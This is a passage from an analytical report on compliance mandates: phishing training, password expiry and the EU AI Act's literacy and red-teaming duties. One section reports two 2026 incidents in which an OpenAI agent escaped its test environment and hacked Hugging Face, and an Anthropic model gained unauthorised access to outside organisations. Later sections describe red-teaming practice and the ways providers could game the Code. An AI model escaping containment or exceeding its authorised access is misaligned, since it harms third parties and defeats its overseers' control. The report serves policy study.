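| Reports of real phishing by employees | 53% |
| Security incident trends | 41% |

In a survey by Haney and colleagues, 56% of respondents agreed that their leaders saw compliance as the most important sign of success, and 47% held that view themselves. One participant thought management treated a green FISMA score as proof of effectiveness. Another said the most successful aspect of their programme was a 99.9% completion rate among more than 40,000 employees. Many others objected that completion shows only that people got through the course.

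Haney and colleagues asked managers who made decisions about the programmes what data would show them that training was valuable. Of the 29 who replied, 17 mentioned security incidents and only seven mentioned completion rates. Staff may therefore overestimate how much their leaders care about compliance, or managers may want better data than they get. Incident data are hard to use, and 48% of respondents found it challenging to combine training data with data from other teams. One asked how anyone could attribute incidents to training when there are so many ways to attack a system.

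Seventy-seven percent of respondents rated their programmes moderately or very successful, although 44% found it challenging to decide what to measure or how. Meyer and Rowan's theory would lead us to expect this, but a survey of people judging their own work cannot show whether the ratings were accurate.

In *Exploring Government Security Awareness Programs*, Jacobs, Haney and colleagues on the same NIST team attribute part of the problem to strict federal requirements. They write that these requirements often lead agencies to measure success by completion instead of by changes in attitudes and behaviour. The survey supports this interpretation but doesn't prove it, because it had no comparison group of programmes without such requirements. According to Executive Gov (2024), NIST's revised guidance on training programmes has since addressed the difficulty of measuring their impact.

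### Why everyone keeps the record

Auditors' preference for records also affects what an organisation's leaders care about. One participant in the NIST study complained that auditors "rarely comment on the quality or likely effectiveness of training content" and do not run their own tests. The participant added that leaders then concentrate on whatever the auditors measure.

The accounting scholar Michael Power described a wider version of this problem in his 1997 book *The Audit Society*, arguing that audits can spread through an organisation while having little to do with its main goals. In a passage that Bromley and colleagues quote, Power suggests that one sign of decoupling is a special unit set up to manage the audit. The organisation is audited, but the unit handles the audit and everyone else carries on as before.

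*Modelling the microfoundations of the audit society* (Power, 2021) offers an explanation of why the process keeps going. Power argues that producing an audit trail, the records that let an outsider trace what an organisation did, also trains people to think in terms of producing the next one. San Diego's personnel system is a mechanical example, since each completion it logs sets the date of the next course. The paper is theoretical and does not measure how strong the effect is. Power also argues that auditing does not inherently undermine an organisation's values and can add to them.

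Vendors make this routine easy to maintain by selling the lessons, reminders and completion log together, and a company can show the log to an auditor. KnowBe4, one such vendor, reports in *What is a Good Completion Percentage for Security and Compliance Training?* that many customers achieve completion rates of 97% to 99%. It advises customers not to rely on completion alone and suggests adding assessments, audit results and users' ratings. This is sensible, but the audit results may themselves be based on the completion log, and users can enjoy a course that does not change their behaviour. Vendors have little commercial reason to run a trial that might show their product does nothing, although some give customers the click data that such a trial would need.

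Insurers have a different interest, since they lose money when a customer suffers a breach. Their claims records could in principle show whether customers who train their staff make fewer claims. But an insurer must decide whether to cover a company before any loss occurs, and it can easily ask on a form whether the company trains its staff. The customer pays for the course, so asking costs the insurer almost nothing, even if the answer does little to predict claims.

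Managers face the most lopsided choice. If a manager cancels the annual course and an employee later clicks a phishing link that causes a breach, the manager cannot prove that the employee would have clicked anyway. If the manager keeps the course and the same breach happens, the manager can show that the organisation took the accepted precaution. Meyer and Rowan described this use of formal procedures in 1977, observing that managers whose plans had failed could use economic forecasts to show that they had acted prudently. The argument is persuasive, but neither their essay nor the phishing trials measured how often managers keep training for this reason.

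### Courts and symbolic compliance

Records protect a manager more if courts accept them, and research on employment discrimination shows how that can happen. After the US Civil Rights Act of 1964, many employers adopted anti-harassment policies, complaint procedures and formal evaluations. *When organizations rule* (Edelman, Krieger and colleagues, 2011) analysed a random sample of 1,024 federal court opinions from 1965 to 1999 to see how judges treated these measures.

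Edelman and colleagues found that judges increasingly took the presence of such structures as a sign that an employer had not discriminated. They call this process legal endogeneity. Organisations respond to a vague law by creating procedures, the procedures become accepted as a mark of good management, and judges then use them to decide what the law requires. The organisations that a law regulates therefore help to define compliance with it. Judges were most likely to defer when the plaintiffs had little power, and when the case depended on something about the organisation that a court could not observe.

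Krieger, Best and Edelman (2015), in *When "Best Practices" Win, Employees Lose*, found that employers did much better in cases where judges relied on such structures without examining them. This association does not prove that deference changed the result, because employers with good procedures may also have had stronger cases.

Security training has the features that made judges likely to defer in the cases Edelman studied. Duties such as HIPAA's "reasonable and appropriate" protection are vague, and a court cannot directly observe how ready a workforce is for an attack. A judge might therefore treat a training programme as evidence of reasonable care. But those cases concerned discrimination, and Edelman's data end in 1999, before most of today's data breach law existed. It is still an open question whether courts treat security training the same way.

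### Compulsory password changes

Rules that force people to change their passwords every few months also outlived much of the evidence for them. In this case, the main standard-setter eventually reversed its advice.

The US Department of Defense set out the reasoning in its *Password Management Guideline* of 1985. If a password lasts for a time *L*, an attacker makes *R* guesses per unit of time and there are *S* possible passwords, the chance of a correct guess during the password's lifetime is

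*P* = *L* × *R* / *S*

Halving the lifetime halves the chance. The guideline recommended changing passwords at least once a year, and many organisations later settled on 90 days.

The formula makes frequent changes look more useful than they are. Suppose there are 10 million equally likely passwords and an attacker tries 1,000 a day. The chance of guessing a password is 3.6% if it lasts 360 days and 0.9% if it lasts 90 days. But an attacker who keeps trying for 360 days gets four 90-day periods, and the chance of guessing at least one of the passwords is still about 3.55%. Frequent changes therefore do very little to stop guessing. They might shut out someone who has already stolen a password, provided the new one is hard to work out from the old.

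Zhang, Monrose and Reiter tested that condition in *The Security of Modern Password Expiration* (2010), using old passwords from more than 7,700 accounts at a university that had required a change every three months. People often made small, predictable changes, such as adding one to a number. For 17% of the accounts, someone who knew an earlier password could guess a later one in fewer than five attempts. An attacker who also had a stolen file of encrypted passwords could find 41% of the new ones within about three seconds each. Chiasson and van Oorschot concluded in *Quantifying the Security Advantage of Password Expiration Policies* (2015) that the benefit of expiry was minor at best.

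NIST changed its position in June 2017, when its *Digital Identity Guidelines* advised organisations not to require regular password changes and to force a change only if there was evidence that the password had been compromised. That year Bill Burr, who had written NIST's influential 2003 password guidance, told *The Wall Street Journal* that he regretted much of it. He had found little data on real passwords and had relied heavily on a paper from the mid-1980s. In 2025 NIST went from advising against mandatory regular changes to prohibiting them.

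Other rules took longer to change. NIST's own catalogue of security controls called for maximum password lifetimes until its 2020 revision. The payment card standard still requires a password change every 90 days where only a password protects an account, unless the company continuously assesses the account's security and adjusts access accordingly. This rule is narrower than the one it replaced, but it can still require a company to do something that NIST now advises against.

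As with phishing training, compliance did not ensure the intended result. Organisations enforced password expiry and people changed their passwords, but often in ways that defeated the rule's purpose. Expiry was probably easier to abandon than training because researchers could test it on old passwords without asking an employer to exempt anyone, and because NIST offered a replacement that auditors could check. NIST's 2017 guidelines required organisations to compare new passwords with a list of common and leaked ones, so a security manager could drop expiry and still point to an approved precaution.

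### What mandates can still achieve

A mandate may be worth having even if the training it requires does little to reduce clicks, because it may bring money and attention to security. A participant in the NIST study said audits did not identify effectiveness but did help to "increase management awareness and attention to supporting these programs". Among those who answered a question about how they used their effectiveness data, 42% used it to justify more resources. These answers support the claim, but they come from people whose budgets may depend on the mandate. Also, only 35% of respondents thought their programme had adequate funding and staff.

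Mandates also set a minimum for organisations that would otherwise do nothing, such as the ambulance company in the HHS example. The trials provide little evidence about these organisations, because most of the employees counted as untrained had received other training. Checking compliance can increase how much training is delivered. Haney and colleagues report that many agencies disable the accounts of employees who miss the training deadline, and that this raises completion rates.

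A specific duty also makes legal responsibility clearer. If a law requires training, a regulator can act against an organisation that provided none without having to prove that a course would have prevented a breach. The HHS case supports this point too. But the same clarity lets an organisation with complete records use them in its defence, as employers did in the discrimination cases.

An office created for show can start to do real work. *From Ritual to Reality* (András Tilcsik, 2010) describes a post-communist government agency that at first adopted a formal budgeting system largely for appearances. The people it hired to run the system believed in it and eventually helped put it into practice. A security team hired to satisfy an auditor might likewise begin to improve filters or investigate incidents. In the NIST survey, 79% of programmes ran activities beyond the required annual course.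 One participant said that their organisation had built a security culture since training became compulsory in the early 2000s.

None of this shows how often symbolic offices become useful, or what determines whether they do. *Working Law*, Edelman's 2016 book on civil rights compliance, argues that many structures that appear to prohibit discrimination do little to reduce it. A later essay on the book, *Structure, Agency, and Working Law* (2019), leaves the question of when symbolic structures might be effective to future research. Tilcsik's agency suggests that the beliefs of the people hired are one such condition, but it is a single case, and a mandate that makes an organisation fill a post cannot make the person hired believe in the work.

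## Mandatory AI training for staff

Article 4 of the EU's AI Act is the closest parallel to a security awareness mandate. It concerns what staff know about AI systems, not how the systems are built. It covers organisations in every sector that develop AI systems and put them on the market ("providers") or use them at work ("deployers"). A hospital, a haulage firm and a self-employed translator are all deployers if they use a chatbot for work. Article 4 has applied since 2 February 2025, but the EU rewrote it in July 2026, days before national authorities could start enforcing it.

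### The wording before and after July 2026

Under the 2024 text, providers and deployers had to do their best to give "a sufficient level of AI literacy" to their staff and to others who operate AI for them, such as contractors. The Act's definition of AI literacy includes the skills to use AI in an informed way and an awareness of its opportunities, risks and possible harms. The Act did not say what level was sufficient, but employers had to consider what their staff already knew, where they would use the system and whom it would affect.

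Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) prints the old and new versions together. Employers must now take measures "to support the development of AI literacy", but under a new sentence they need not guarantee "any specific level of AI literacy of any individual". The amendment removes the word "sufficient", although *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*, by the law firm White & Case, still uses it to describe the amended duty.

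The old version of Article 4 specified a result, though a vague one that concerned knowledge rather than harm, while the new version requires only an effort. Neither version requires a yearly course, unlike the payment card standard. Article 4 is closer to a management-based rule because employers choose measures to suit their own risks, but it does not require them to write a plan.

### How the duty became softer

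The European Commission wanted to go further and remove employers' AI literacy duty entirely. In November 2025 it proposed the Digital Omnibus on AI, a package of amendments to the Act under which the Commission and the member states would only "encourage" employers to train their staff, as William Fry's *EU Digital Omnibus Proposal Key AI Proposals* (2025) explains.

The Commission gave its reasons in the proposal's fifth recital, which appears with the rival drafts in *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), a table from the negotiations. It argued that the general duty was ineffective because one solution could not suit every organisation, and that compliance was a particular burden for smaller firms. It judged the duty ineffective based on what stakeholders had told it, not on any test of what employees had learnt.

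Money was also a factor. In *Digital Omnibus on AI*, a briefing for the European Parliament, Niestadt (2026) reports that the Commission estimated the literacy change would save businesses €222.75 million a year, more than half of the €429.5 million that the whole package might save. The Commission did not do a separate impact assessment because it considered the amendments technical.

Telecoms industry groups supported the literacy change. The consumer organisation BEUC objected to it, and a European doctors' association wanted to keep the duty to ensure a sufficient level of AI literacy. The EU's data protection bodies also opposed the change. According to Reed Smith's *EDPB EDPS issue joint opinion on the EU Digital Omnibus on AI*, they argued that literacy helps people protect fundamental rights and supports compliance with the law. In the EDPB's *114th Plenary meeting*, they recommended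 that any new public duty to promote literacy add to employers' responsibilities, not replace them.

The Council, which represents national governments, adopted its position on 13 March 2026 and largely kept the Commission's approach. It added that a board of national representatives should recommend common objectives, and noted that other articles would still require training for some staff. Parliament preferred to keep but weaken the duty on employers. *Parliament's emerging position on the Digital Omnibus on AI* (Niestadt, 2026) describes a committee text under which providers and deployers would support the improvement of AI literacy among their staff. Parliament adopted its position on 26 March, reached a deal with the Council on 7 May and approved the deal on 16 June (European Parliamentary Research Service, 2026).

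Under the final Article 4, employers keep a legal duty, as Parliament wanted, and the board must adopt recommendations, as the Council wanted. The Commission must also publish practical examples of how to comply.

Those examples may matter more than the wording of the duty. The Commission already publishes a collection of literacy programmes that companies have submitted, but it does not evaluate them, and copying one does not guarantee compliance. If it draws its official examples from such submissions, employers will help define what the law requires of them, much as Edelman and colleagues found in employment discrimination law.

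### Guidance on measurement, records and certificates

The Commission published its guidance as a set of questions and answers on 7 May 2025, according to Covington's *European Commission publishes Q&A on AI literacy*. The European Commission's *AI Literacy* (2025) describes the minimum as a general understanding of AI within the organisation, and measures that reflect its role, the risks of its systems and what its staff already know. Asking people to read a system's instructions may not be enough. A company whose staff only use ChatGPT to write advertisements or translate text should still tell them about risks such as hallucination, in which a model presents invented information as fact.

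The Commission asked for little proof of compliance. It wrote that Article 4 creates no obligation to measure what employees know, and Spain's AI regulator, AESIA, reproduces that answer. The Commission also wrote that "there is no need for a certificate" and that organisations can keep an internal record of training and other guidance.

In *EU AI Act Article 4*, an article for freelancers on a job platform's website, Clemens (2026) reports that the Commission updated the guidance on 27 July 2026 and quotes the same lines on certificates and records. The answer on measurement dates from when the law still required a sufficient level of literacy, and an obligation to test staff would be even harder to find in the amended text.

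Germany's federal network agency, the Bundesnetzagentur, which enforces the Act there, takes a similar position in *AI literacy*. It does not require standard courses, outside certification or regular advance checks. It recommends that organisations record what each measure covered, how long it lasted and who took part, so that they can prove "at any time" that they comply. It also suggests evaluating whether the measures met their objectives, but employers set those objectives themselves.

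Employers may still worry about fines. Cabral (2025) pointed out that the AI Act's own list of fines does not include breaches of Article 4. The Commission says national authorities can impose penalties under national law and are more likely to do so when an incident results from a lack of training. Some vendors exploit this uncertainty. *Formations IA* (2026), a September opinion article in Journal du Net, complained that many French AI courses were selling fear of an AI Act fine, though one article cannot show how common the practice is.

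### Where an employer's proof ends

A furniture retailer might have 40 customer service agents who use a chatbot to draft replies about returns and warranties. The main risk would be that an agent sends a customer a draft containing a made-up refund rule.

Article 4 gives the retailer a duty, which is the first of the five steps from a rule to protection. For the second step, a manager lists the tools the agents use and arranges a 45-minute course that explains hallucination and teaches agents to check every draft against the returns policy. For the third, the retailer records the course's date, content and attendees. It has now followed the German agency's advice on records and could answer an inspector well.

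The fourth step is whether an agent with 30 messages waiting checks the draft, and the fifth is whether fewer customers receive false information. The retailer's records cover neither. The attendance list looks the same whether an agent learnt nothing or now checks every reply.

The retailer has the chatbot's drafts and the replies its agents sent, so it could easily learn more by putting deliberate errors into some drafts in a controlled exercise and counting how many the agents corrected. Article 4 does not require such a test, and the attendance list carries less risk, because a poor test result would be an awkward document to have if a customer later sued.

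### The Interface framework

In *An operational framework for AI literacy in the workplace*, a brief for the European think tank Interface, Velasco, Pal and Schneider (2026) found no published evidence that any public or private AI literacy programme achieves what Article 4 requires. They suggest three reasons. First, companies mostly train people to be productive with AI, while the law is about whether they understand how it fails. Second, vendors can sell courses that look compliant without testing whether anyone has learnt anything. Third, there is no good AI literacy test for the workplace. Lintner's 2024 review found that researchers had designed the validated tests for students and the general public, and had checked few of them beyond basic validity.

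The programmes may work despite the lack of published evidence, and some employers may have useful results that they keep private. But an employer choosing a course today has little evidence beyond the vendor's claims.

Velasco and colleagues propose that training should depend on how a person uses AI, not on seniority or technical background. Their three tiers are cumulative, so people in the highest tier also need the knowledge in the two below.

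| Tier | Who it covers | What they need to understand | Proposed evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | Everyone working for the organisation, including contractors | What AI is, which systems the organisation uses, common risks | Record of awareness training or an equivalent |
| Operational | People whose jobs require them to use AI | Limits of their own systems, how to check outputs, when to escalate a problem | Training records and a written explanation of why the training fits the role |
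| Oversight | People who operate or oversee high-risk systems | How to spot malfunctions and bias, and when to override the system | Documented assessment of competence, reviewed at least once a year |

An employer would list its AI systems and the people who use them, assign each person to a tier, train them, record what it did and why, and review the arrangements when systems or roles change. The retailer's agents would be in the operational tier because they draft replies with the chatbot as part of their job.

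Tiered training would be better than giving everyone the same course, since an agent who drafts replies and a colleague who occasionally asks a chatbot for a recipe face different risks. But it would add little to what the employer can prove. In the two lower tiers, which would cover most people, the evidence would still be a training record. Only the oversight tier includes an assessment of what a person can do.

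Velasco and colleagues argue against introducing certificates until governments have commissioned a validated test of learning. Without one, a certificate would make untested courses look rigorous and reward box-ticking. The United Kingdom already gives a government-backed digital badge to people who complete short courses that meet a national benchmark. Such a badge can help employers compare courses by content, but it does not show that holders catch more errors.

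The brief came out on 25 August, after the amendment had taken effect, but it describes the provisional agreement of May 2026. Its account of the softer duty also fits the final text, which uses the same central phrase. But its opening summary presents "a sufficient level" as the current obligation.

### Stricter duties for high-risk systems

The Act sets stricter requirements for people who oversee high-risk systems, such as systems that help select job applicants or assess credit. Under Article 26, a deployer must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. The amendment kept this duty but postponed the high-risk rules to December 2027 at the earliest.

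Article 26 differs from Article 4 in ways that affect the phishing comparison. It concerns a small group with a defined job, so an employer could feasibly test each of them on realistic cases. It also makes competence a condition of doing the job, so an employer that puts an untrained person in charge of a credit-scoring system breaches the rule even if it has offered everyone a course. Overseers also need the authority to intervene, because spotting a bad decision doesn't protect anyone if they can't stop it.

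Article 14 requires providers to design high-risk systems so that these overseers can remain aware of the main danger they face, automation bias, which is the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output. But being aware of the bias doesn't guarantee that they will avoid it. A person can define automation bias correctly in a quiz and then approve a wrong recommendation an hour later.

### Experiments on over-reliance

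Over-reliance means accepting an AI system's output when it is wrong. Researchers can measure it by giving people a mix of right and wrong answers and counting how many wrong ones they accept. They also need to count the right answers people reject, because a course that made everyone distrust AI would reduce over-reliance but make the tool useless.

Puppart and Aru tested whether brief AI training reduces over-reliance in *Short-term AI literacy intervention does not reduce over-reliance on incorrect ChatGPT recommendations* (2025). They randomly assigned high school students to a control group or to a group that read a text on how ChatGPT works, where it fails and how to use it properly. The students then solved maths puzzles with suggestions from ChatGPT, half of which were wrong. Across both groups, students accepted 52.1% of the wrong suggestions. The text did not significantly reduce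 that share, but the students who had read it ignored more of the correct suggestions.

Of these experiments, this one is most like a basic awareness course, and its result is discouraging. But a short text is a weak way to teach, and students solving puzzles have less at stake than employees whose mistakes affect customers.

Much longer training does not remove the problem either. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (Qazi, Ali and colleagues, 2025) reports a study of 44 doctors in Pakistan who had all completed 20 hours of AI training, including how to evaluate a model's output critically. Each doctor diagnosed six written cases with advice from ChatGPT. For half the doctors, chosen at random, the advice contained deliberate errors in three of the cases. Those doctors scored 73.3% on average, compared with 84.9% for the others,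 and the difference was 14 percentage points after statistical adjustment.

The experiment shows that trained doctors can still be misled. Untrained doctors might have done worse, but the experiment didn't include any, so it cannot show whether the training helped.

An older experiment suggests that the wrong kind of training can do harm. In *Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier* (2023), Dell'Acqua, McFowland and colleagues gave management consultants a business problem that they had chosen because GPT-4 tended to get it wrong. About 84% of the consultants who worked without AI reached the right answer, compared with 70% of those who used GPT-4 and 60% of those who used it after a short introduction to writing good prompts. The introduction may have made people more confident in the tool without making them better at spotting its mistakes. Velasco and colleagues similarly warn that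 staff can be fluent in prompting and still fail to recognise misleading output.

These experiments used different people, tasks and lessons, and none followed employees through months of normal work, so they are much weaker evidence than the large phishing trials. But they still give employers a reason to doubt that a general lesson on AI's limits will make people check its output.

### How far the phishing comparison holds

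Article 4 has several of the features that weakened security training. It covers a very broad group of people, so the cheapest way to comply is to give everyone the same general course. Checking an AI system's output is also a secondary task for most employees, as security is. A customer service agent's job is to answer customers, and careful checking takes up some of the time that the chatbot was supposed to save. Employers' evidence of compliance is again mostly attendance records.

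Few people want to become good at spotting phishing, but many want to get more out of AI. Velasco and colleagues cite a 2026 Microsoft survey of more than 20,000 knowledge workers who use AI, in which 58% said they were producing work they could not have produced without it. Microsoft sells AI tools, and the survey covered only people who already used them, but the result makes it plausible that staff would pay attention to a lesson on the tools they use. They may be more interested in learning how to get faster results than how to check them.

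The retailer's agents also get more practice than employees in the San Diego trial, who each received one simulated phishing message a month and usually saw no lesson. The agents use their chatbot all day, so they can apply a lesson at once and repeat it until it becomes a habit. But daily use can just as easily strengthen a bad habit if they don't discover their mistakes. An agent who passes on a refund rule the chatbot invented learns something when an angry customer comes back, but may learn that checking is unnecessary if nobody notices the error.

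Article 4 also gives employers more freedom to test which training works. Annual security mandates made it hard for researchers to keep an untrained control group. Article 4 sets no format or timetable, so an employer could train all its staff and still compare two methods. It could randomly assign half to a general course and half to practice correcting faulty drafts, then compare how many errors each group missed.

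## Mandatory red-teaming of AI models

Article 4 concerns what staff know about AI. Other rules require developers to red-team their models, which means trying to make them fail in order to find and fix faults before they cause harm. The US military used the term "red team" as early as the 1960s for people who modelled the Soviet Union's behaviour, and computer security specialists later adopted it.

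A US executive order of October 2023 gave an early official definition of AI red-teaming, "a structured testing effort to find flaws and vulnerabilities in an AI system", and told federal agencies to develop guidelines for it. *Red-Teaming for Generative AI* (Feffer, Sinha and colleagues, 2024) objected that the definition left open which flaws testers should look for, who should take part and what should happen to the findings. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. The EU has since answered some of the paper's questions in detail.

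### What EU law requires

Article 55 of the AI Act applies to providers of general-purpose AI models with systemic risk. General-purpose models can perform a wide range of tasks, and systemic risks are risks of serious, large-scale harm that arise from the capabilities of the most advanced models. *Article 55*, as published by the Future of Life Institute, requires these providers to evaluate their models with state-of-the-art methods, "including conducting and documenting adversarial testing", which includes red-teaming. They must also reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and protect their models against cyberattack. The article does not specify who should do the testing, how long it should take or what result would rule out a release.

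Most of the detail is in the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which the Commission published in July 2025. Its Safety and Security chapter concerns only the providers covered by Article 55. The independent experts who led the drafting assumed there would be about 5 to 15 such providers. Signing the Code is voluntary. A company that signs can use it to demonstrate compliance, although *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) notes that following the Code is not conclusive evidence. A company that does not sign must show the Commission another adequate way of complying.

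The Code has a kind of pass mark, which each company sets for itself. The *Safety & Security Chapter*, reproduced by the Future of Life Institute, requires a company to define measurable levels of risk, mainly in terms of what a model can do, and to justify how it will use them to decide whether a risk is acceptable. The company must leave a safety margin for errors in its tests and for safeguards that people might get around. It may proceed with a model only if it finds the risks acceptable. Otherwise it must add safeguards, restrict or withdraw the model as necessary, and assess the risks again.

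This is mainly a management-based rule, since the company writes its own plan and must follow it. The European Commission's *Third Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) left out numerical targets, or key performance indicators, and strengthened the reporting commitments instead. It also told readers not to expect such indicators in the final version. Security training rules rely heavily on reporting too, but a company under the Code has much more to report than attendance.

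### Enforcement since August 2026

The Commission has been able to enforce these duties only since 2 August 2026. It can now evaluate models, restrict access to them and fine a provider up to 3% of its global turnover or €15 million, according to *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026). *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026) put the evaluation unit's staff at 36, while the experts who drafted the chapter had called for a safety unit of 100.

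On 24 August the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models, sent its first formal requests for information. Providers of models with systemic risk received additional questions about Article 55, as Mätzler reports in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*.

Two incidents that summer gave the AI Office a difficult first case. An OpenAI agent, a model that can carry out computer tasks by itself, escaped its testing environment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models. An Anthropic model gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported in October that the EU was investigating both companies. *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026) reported that both companies had already handed over documents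 voluntarily, but the AI Office judged these insufficient and sent formal requests. The EU's technology commissioner said the requests covered security, external evaluation and the monitoring of how people use models.

In September, a Commission spokesman said the Commission could restrict, withdraw or even recall models in extreme cases (Cornelißen, 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*). As of 6 December, the Commission was still assessing the companies' replies, and formal investigations could open that month (Stanciuc, 2026, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*).

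Lawyers dispute whether the Act covers such incidents. Its definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they are put on the market, and some lawyers argue that this exclusion covers testing. However, Article 55 requires providers to assess risks that may stem from a model's development as well as its use. If the exclusion does cover testing, the Act would require companies to test a model for dangerous behaviour but might not cover harm the model causes during those tests.

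### Choosing the threat and the testers

An exercise can formally satisfy these rules and still reveal little, depending on the choices the company makes at each stage. Feffer and colleagues documented how much those choices varied in early practice. They surveyed 104 research papers and examined six exercises on models including OpenAI's GPT-4, Microsoft's Bing Chat and two versions of Anthropic's Claude. They had only public information about the exercises, so the companies may have done more than they disclosed.

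The Code requires every signatory to consider four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control over a model; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. The developer decides how many scenarios to examine for each risk and in how much detail, as long as both are "appropriate". For example, a developer that wants to know whether its new model would help criminals break into hospital computer systems must first describe who the criminals are, what skills they have and how they would use the model.

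A developer could test only for a lone amateur who asks the model direct questions. Even if the model refused every time, the developer would not learn how it responds to a skilled gang. The developer could also reuse a list of attacks from earlier exercises, which the model may already be trained to resist. The Code is meant to prevent both shortcuts. Testers must match the skills of the people who might realistically misuse the model, and some of the testing must be open-ended, to find behaviour that nobody predicted.

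Research can have a narrow scope too. Of the 104 papers, 69 dealt only with risks whose seriousness people dispute, such as hate speech, and 19 only with risks that Feffer and colleagues considered unacceptable in any context, such as leaks of private information. They argued that this emphasis drew attention away from the clearer dangers. The count covers published research, and companies may test for a different mix of risks in private.

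The developer then needs testers. Feffer and colleagues found three types of team, each with its own blind spots.

| Testers | Time | Access to the model | Likely blind spot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experts chosen for the exercise | Six to seven months in two exercises | Usually the ordinary interface, sometimes a version without safeguards | Risks outside the chosen experts' fields |
| Crowdworkers or visitors to an event | About 30 to 50 minutes per task | The ordinary interface only | Faults that take longer to find |
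| Other language models | Depends on computing power | Usually full access to the model's inner workings | Harms missing from the data used to recognise bad answers |

The developer's own employees know the model best, but Feffer and colleagues warn that an internal team may never recommend blocking a release because it has a conflict of interest. Outside testers may be more willing to recommend it but usually cannot enforce it. The Code requires both internal and external evaluation. External evaluators must be financially and operationally independent of the company and free to reach their own conclusions.

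Under one of the two exceptions, a company can do without external evaluators if it searched early, for example through a public call open for 20 business days, and failed to appoint anyone qualified. It must then allow for the extra uncertainty when it judges the risk. A company that wanted to avoid outsiders could issue a call with unattractive terms and document the lack of suitable applicants.

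The other exception applies if the model is about as safe as, or safer than, an existing reference model. Its scores on relevant tests must be no higher than the reference model's, apart from minor increases that do not materially raise the risk. This avoids repeating work for a small update. But the reference model can be one that was on the market before the Code appeared, even if it never went through the Code's full risk assessment. The company must know the reference model well and have no other reasonable grounds to think its risks unacceptable. The reliability of the exception therefore depends on how well the company judges the older model.

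### Model version, access and time

Testers in the hospital exercise need to study the model both with and without its safeguards. The finished version shows whether the safeguards hold. If it refuses to help, however, testers cannot tell how much damage the model could do if someone later got past its refusals, so they also need a version without safeguards to see what it is capable of.

The Code requires adequate access for evaluators, which can include a version of the model with the fewest safeguards and the written reasoning that some models produce before they answer. Evaluators must also have the model in a form that matches its expected use. If customers will get an agent that can run software, testing it in a chat window is not enough. But much of the deeper access is required only "as appropriate", so the developer, which controls the model, could disagree with the evaluators about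 how much access the evaluators need.

Too little time can undermine an exercise even when the testers are good and have full access. Feffer and colleagues found that testers under time limits repeatedly probed areas where harmful output was easy to produce and neglected others. Under the Code, at least 20 business days is appropriate for most risks and methods. That figure is guidance, and the duty is to provide enough time to design, run and analyse the tests.

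The number of attempts also matters, because someone who wants to misuse a model can try again. If a model has a 10% chance of completing a harmful task on each independent attempt, the chance of at least one success in five attempts is

1 − 0.9⁵ ≈ 41%

A report based on single attempts could therefore make a model look much safer than it would be if a persistent attacker used it. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025) compares eight companies' testing effort with the Code. It notes that, for Claude Sonnet 4.5, Anthropic reported results over five attempts in some weapons-related evaluations and flexible limits on how long the model could work in cyber evaluations. Such details help outsiders judge whether a model scored low because it lacks the capability or because it was poorly tested.

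### From findings to a release decision

Signatories must send the AI Office a report before putting a model on the market. The report must include all test results relevant to understanding the systemic risks, explain how the company ran and scored the tests, and give at least five random samples of the model's inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation. Random selection stops the company from picking only reassuring examples, but five samples will usually miss an uncommon fault. If 1% of outputs were harmful, five samples would include a harmful one only about 5% of the time. The AI Office can ask for more samples.

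These records are far more informative than an attendance list, but a report can describe the tests accurately without drawing attention to what the company chose not to test. Feffer and colleagues recommend that reports name any significant risk areas that testers knowingly left out.

Companies published examples of harmful behaviour from only three of the six exercises. For one of those, Anthropic released a full set of 38,961 attacks. No company gave the complete cost of its exercise, which makes it hard for outsiders to judge how much testing is affordable. Secrecy can be justified, since a detailed account of a fault may help someone exploit it. The Code now requires public summaries of risk assessments and safeguards. AI Frontiers' *How the EU's Code of Practice Advances AI Safety* calls this a significant improvement, noting that companies publish documents about their models inconsistently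 and that many of these omit safety evaluations entirely.

The developer must then fix the faults. The quickest way to improve the test results would be to make the model refuse the exact requests the testers used, but slightly different requests might still work. A better check would be to have the revised model tested by people who had not seen the original list. The Code requires signatories to test whether their safeguards work under deliberate attack and check whether anyone has bypassed them.

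The fixes in the six exercises ranged from training a model jointly with another model that attacked it to ideas that remained conceptual. Companies often gave few specifics, and there was no standard way to report improvement, so Feffer and colleagues often found it hard to tell whether a company had dealt with the risks its testers identified.

Finally, the developer decides whether to release the model. All six exercises found problematic behaviour, but none led the developer to withhold the model. This does not show that the exercises failed, because a company that fixes a fault may have good reason to go ahead, and six cases are too few to show how often testing should stop a release. But the result would be the same if the companies had already decided to launch regardless of the findings.

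Under the Code, a company that judges a risk unacceptable cannot simply launch anyway. But it could set its limit just above the level it expects the model to reach, or schedule the tests so close to an announced launch that its managers would be reluctant to call anything unacceptable. The company in the hospital example would be more credible if it had written down, before testing began, which findings would delay the launch and who had the authority to delay it.

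### Newer evidence on practice

Later work suggests that red-teaming has become routine but not uniform. *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* (2025) draws on exercises at Microsoft, where testers try to imitate real attacks on complete products and also test the underlying models. Although its writers red-team professionally, they acknowledge "many open questions" about how to conduct such exercises and consider some scepticism about their efficacy healthy.

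*Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (2025) criticises the field for concentrating on technical flaws in models. It describes the older practice of red teaming as an exercise in critical thinking about whether a proposed solution suits a complex problem. In the hospital example, a technical team might measure how well the model finds weaknesses in software. A broader team might also ask whether the company would notice a customer using the model this way, and how quickly it could cut off access.

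The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Pre deployment External Safety Testing* (2025) compares the same eight companies, five American and three Chinese, with the Code's terms on outside evaluators. Such comparisons can show who tests and what companies disclose, but they are weaker evidence of whether the testing makes a model safer, because a company could hire excellent outside testers and ignore their findings.

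### When a model recognises a test

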